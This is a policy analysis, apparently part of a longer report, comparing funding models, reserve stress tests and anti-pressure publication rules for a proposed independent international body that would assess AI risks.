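Body C should fix the cap in dollars. If it capped donors at 10% of actual income, losing one $2 million donor would push each of the other five above the limit, because $2 million is 11% of the remaining $18 million. They would have to reduce their gifts to $1.6 million each, leaving Body C with $16 million, $4 million less than before the donor left.

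An endowment that spends 4% of its value each year would need $500 million to produce $20 million. Nobody could stop that income, so donor exposure is zero and the concentration index does not apply. But governments would have to pay 25 years of budgets in advance to a body with no track record, and could demand a lot in return before signing. Independent income also might not protect the body's findings from pressure. The World Bank had its own income in 2017, and its staff still raised China's score while the Bank was asking members for more capital.

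A levy would make the developers pay for the study of their own products. Suppose three American companies owe 35%, 25% and 15% of it, and two Chinese companies owe 15% and 10%. The index is 0.24, about the same as with four equal payers. But a company cannot simply refuse a tax, so the payers that matter are the two governments that collect it. The American government would control 75% of the income and the Chinese government 25%. That gives an index of 0.625, which is worse than that of any real body described so far except those with a single sponsor.

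The nearest precedent for industry funding is the Health Effects Institute, an American non-profit founded in 1980 to study vehicle emissions. According to its *HEI Sponsors*, the institute typically receives balanced funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's carmakers. Industry groups had attacked two studies that linked fine-particle pollution to early deaths, and in 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that largely confirmed them. This is modest evidence that companies can pay for research without softening it, at least when a regulator pays the other half. The institute still depends on one government agency for about half its funding, and its *Strategic Research Plan* (2025) puts a high priority on flexible budgets.

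| Way of paying | Largest payer's share | Concentration index | Equivalent number of equal payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership fees on the UN scale | 22% | 0.104 | 9.6 |
| Pooled fund, 10% cap | 10% | 0.07 | 14 |
| Endowment | 0% | none | none |
| Levy, counted by company | 35% | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| Levy, counted by collecting government | 75% | 0.625 | 1.6 |

These shares also affect what Body C writes before anybody threatens it. Suppose naming a particular company in a report is worth $1 million, and Body C could lose one year of its largest payer's money by doing so. By the rule for yielding to threats, it should name the company unless the chance of losing that payer is above 23% under fees, 50% under the capped fund or 7% under the levy. With an endowment, it never has a financial reason to omit the name.

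### Testing the budgets

Suppose Body C has saved $5 million, enough for three months' spending, and does not cut costs when its income falls. In the first test, the largest payer leaves after a critical report. Under the levy, this means the American government stops collecting it.

In the second test, a company withdraws access to its models, and Body C spends an extra $1.5 million a year to test public versions and commission outside research. Under the levy, the company that pays 35% also withholds its share while it fights the charge in court.

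In the third case, the host organisation runs out of cash and freezes its accounts for six months. Body C must buy the payroll and office services the host used to supply, for $1 million a year. Under the fee model, members pay through the host, so the freeze also traps all of Body C's income.

| Way of paying | Largest payer leaves | Company withdraws access | Host runs short of cash | Reserve needed |
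|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership fees | 14 months | 40 months | 3 months | $10.5m |
| Pooled fund, 10% cap | 30 months | 40 months | 60 months | $4m |
| Endowment | no loss | 40 months | 60 months | $3m |
| Levy | 4 months | 7 months | 60 months | $30m |

The first three results columns show how long the $5 million would last. The last column shows the reserve needed to cover the worst of the three events, allowing two years to replace a lost payer or lost access and six months for the host's freeze. Two years is a guess, but one year's notice of the American departure was too short for WHO.

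The pooled fund's $4 million is too low because it allows for only one donor leaving, and large donors cut their aid together in 2025. If three of the six largest left Body C at the same time, the $5 million would last 10 months, and lasting two years would take $12 million. If China stopped paying fees along with the United States, the fee-funded body would have 7 months and would need almost $17 million. If a market crash cut the value of an endowment by a fifth, Body C would lose $4 million a year, nearly as much as if the United States stopped paying fees.

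A reserve of $12 million would cover about seven months of Body C's spending, far more than many bodies keep. IPBES's *Financial procedures for the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services* requires a working reserve of 10% of the yearly budget, which for Body C would be $2 million. The United Nations set its Working Capital Fund at $250 million for 2025, less than one month of its regular budget.

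The IPCC, which runs on voluntary contributions, has faced something close to the first test. In a paper for its March 2026 session, the IPCC (2026) reported that it spent 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025 and received 3.8 million. It began 2026 with 14.7 million francs, or 20 months of that year's planned spending. It wants to keep 5 million, about seven months' spending, so that it can close down in an orderly way if it must.

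The paper combines three levels of income with three levels of spending. If gifts stay at the 2025 level and spending follows the plan, the balance falls below 5 million francs in the second half of 2027 and runs out by the end of 2028, before the current reports are finished. With severe cuts, the same gifts would be enough, but the IPCC would have to hold every meeting online and stop translating its reports. In June 2026, the IPCC told delegates that only 19% of the year's approved budget had arrived, according to PINA, a Pacific news service.

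The IPCC's savings have given it about three years to find new money, which strongly supports building a reserve early. But a large balance may give finance ministries an excuse to pay late. The planned cuts would affect readers unequally, because delegates who read English can manage without translations.

The third test is closest to current events. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that in autumn 2025 the UN Secretariat borrowed $250 million from its Working Capital Fund to meet a month's payroll, then $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from closed war-crimes tribunals. In July 2026 the UN's budget chief promised to hold the September meeting of world leaders by "scrounging around and stopping other payments", according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026). The stopped payments could easily include a small scientific panel's funding.

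Judging from the table, this danger seems to depend more on who controls the bank account than on who pays. If members paid their fees directly to Body C, it would survive the host's shortage for as long as the pooled fund does, and it could reduce its reserve to $8.8 million, the amount it would need if the United States left.

Body C should also charge its fees in a single bill for the whole programme. AP's *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026) reported that the American payment would include $125 million towards peacekeeping operations in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The UN bills members for each mission separately, which lets a member in debt choose what to pay for first. If Body C billed separately for its work on chatbots and on weapons, members could earmark their dues in the same way.

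Money makes little difference in the second test. Body C could pay for extra testing for 40 months, but leading developers now release new models every few months, so its evidence on that company would be out of date within about half a year. No reserve would give it access to an unreleased model. Body C would need contracts with several companies that require, say, a year's notice before access ends.

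It could also ask governments. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) suggests that national governments could do most of the data collection and the UN could collate it, as WHO does with epidemic risks. This is cheaper, and governments can compel companies to answer, which Body C cannot. But Body C would then depend on governments for its evidence, as WHO depended on China in January 2020. It should therefore use government tests as a second source, ideally from institutes in more than one country.

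### The plan

The capped pool is the best base for Body C's income. Governments are more likely to set it up than a new system of compulsory fees, and it exposes the body less than a levy does. It should have its own account, a $12 million reserve and a ban on earmarks. The WHO and Gates Foundation figures strongly support banning earmarks to protect the choice of topics. The case for the cap is weaker. It rests mostly on arithmetic and on WHO officials' habit of seeking several donors, and nobody has measured how a cap affects findings.

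IPBES already bans anonymous gifts and writes off pledges that remain unpaid a year after they were due. Its rule on company money is too loose for Body C, because it allows private gifts up to the total of public ones, which would let AI companies supply half the budget. Body C should refuse money from AI developers and from foundations that hold shares in them.

The writers' salaries need extra protection. If drafting and editing cost $5 million of the $20 million, an endowment of $125 million would pay for them permanently, and donors could then threaten funding only for tests, meetings and translations. The *Doing Business* case supports this only in part, because its staff feared their managers more than any donor. The writers would therefore need secure contracts as well as secure funding.

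Raising $20 million without earmarks would still be difficult. The IPCC, with 195 member governments and a famous record, raised less than $5 million in 2025. If Body C raised only $10 million, it should keep the reserve and the cap but commission fewer tests.

The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* calls for predictable resources and clear, consistent criteria for vetting outside money. It notes that the UN digital office, which coordinates the Panel's secretariat, has only a handful of secure posts and relies heavily on voluntary funding. Body C's budget is one way to provide predictable resources and vetting criteria, and it would also provide the pooled funding that Tucker and colleagues asked for.

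### Rules that money cannot supply

Body C should publish on a date that it sets a year ahead, and no donor should see the text before other readers do. WHO kept to its schedule for the sugar report in 2003, while the UN human rights office, which had no such date, took almost a year to finalise its Xinjiang report. This suggests that a fixed date may help a body publish on time, but the two reports differed in many other ways. Body C should also choose the date itself, since Tucker and colleagues criticise the Panel for timing its reports for a yearly political meeting whose calendar it does not control.

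Companies and governments may still find real errors in a draft. Body C could give them ten working days to comment on the factual passages about them, and publish their replies with the report. A company could then correct the date of a test, and readers would see whether it had also asked for softer wording.

The staff should keep a public record of every substantive change between the first complete draft and the final text, with the reason and the name of whoever asked for it. This rule has the strongest evidence of any here. Outsiders could see the Berlin cuts and the change to the Yemen list because earlier versions were public. A record of the prose alone would have missed the changes to *Doing Business*, which were in the data. Body C should therefore save its data automatically at each stage, so that changes to the numbers are recorded without anyone having to report them.

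A public record of every deleted sentence may make scientists argue less freely. Timid drafters may also leave awkward sentences out of the first draft, so comparing drafts would not reveal the omission. Publishing the record with the finished report, without the scientists' names, would reduce the first problem but do little about the second.

The person who decides the text should serve one fixed term of perhaps six years and should not raise money. The evidence for a single term is mixed, since Gro Harlem Brundtland and Michelle Bachelet spoke plainly about China as they were leaving office, but Ban Ki-moon gave in over Yemen in his last year. The evidence for keeping that person out of fundraising is better, since Ban said he gave in because of the threat to other UN programmes.

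Members' terms should also end at different times. According to the United Nations Information Center, the UN Panel's members all serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Governments annoyed by the Panel's work could replace all forty at once. If a third of the seats changed every two years, replacing everyone would take governments four years and three rounds of appointments.

Finally, Body C should publish, within 30 days, any request from a donor, government or company to weaken, delay or drop a finding. Publicity probably ended Antonio Maria Costa's promise to the American government about needle exchange. Mandatory disclosure also protects the staff, who can tell an angry official that they have to publish the request. The rule will work better for letters and emails than for telephone calls, and it cannot reveal the influence of a donor who asks for nothing because the staff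 already know what it wants.

The same list should include refused requests for evidence. A one-line note that a developer had declined to share its misuse records would be easy to add and would help readers judge how much weight to give the chapter.

### How much say governments should have

Oxford's AI governance initiative produced the most complete existing plan for the UN Panel while governments were negotiating. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a council of 40 member states above a committee of independent experts. Working groups would publish preliminary drafts of their reports twice a year. The experts would write an annual report, and any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the wording would take a two-thirds majority.

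On a council of 40, that means 27 votes. One government, however much it paid, would need the votes of 26 others to remove a sentence, whereas at the IPCC a single objection can delay one. The footnotes would also be good for Body C, because they let a government disagree without deleting anything. Early drafts would show what the council had changed.

The weakness is that the council would also have to approve the whole report by two-thirds in a final vote, so 14 states could block it, much as a few governments blocked UNEP's summary in 2025. The council would make budget recommendations too, so the same governments would have influence over both the money and the text. Body C could keep the footnotes and drop the power to amend or approve the report.

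*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed two assessments with different strengths. The UN would lead a broad one involving many governments, and a separate body led by independent scientists would report each year on the risks of advanced AI. The two would coordinate but remain separate. The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report now roughly fit that description. A second assessment is a useful safeguard because a donor who wanted to soften a finding would have to influence two bodies with different sponsors. Body C should therefore not absorb the Panel or the Report.

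### What insulation could cost

Oweke warns that a panel isolated from governments can become irrelevant to them, and credits the IPCC and IPBES with letting governments help set the questions and review the drafts. This is a serious objection to Body C, because ministers are more likely to use a report that answers something they asked. Governments could submit questions publicly, and Body C would have to answer each one or explain why it had not. It should also be free to add its own questions, since Japan's influence on the Fukushima review came largely from deciding what the IAEA would examine.

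Insulation could also leave Body C with less evidence. A company that cannot see drafts and knows its complaints will be published may decide to share nothing. Morse and colleagues propose an industry council that would meet the experts at least three times a year, reasoning that companies share more when contact is regular. That may be true, and the meetings would be harmless if Body C published the minutes. But some companies would still refuse to share evidence, and only a law in the country where a company is based could compel it to.

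That makes the United States and China hard to do without. Morse and colleagues think that leaving the leading AI countries off the council would badly damage the Panel's credibility. Under Body C's cap, each could give at most $2 million, so threatening to withdraw its money would give it little influence, but it would also have little stake in the body. Being unable to steer the body might give the United States another reason to stay away.

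However, a design that gave governments more control probably would not have won American support. The United States objected to the UN Panel's existence, not to its rules, and China voted for the panel's members even though governments cannot approve its text.
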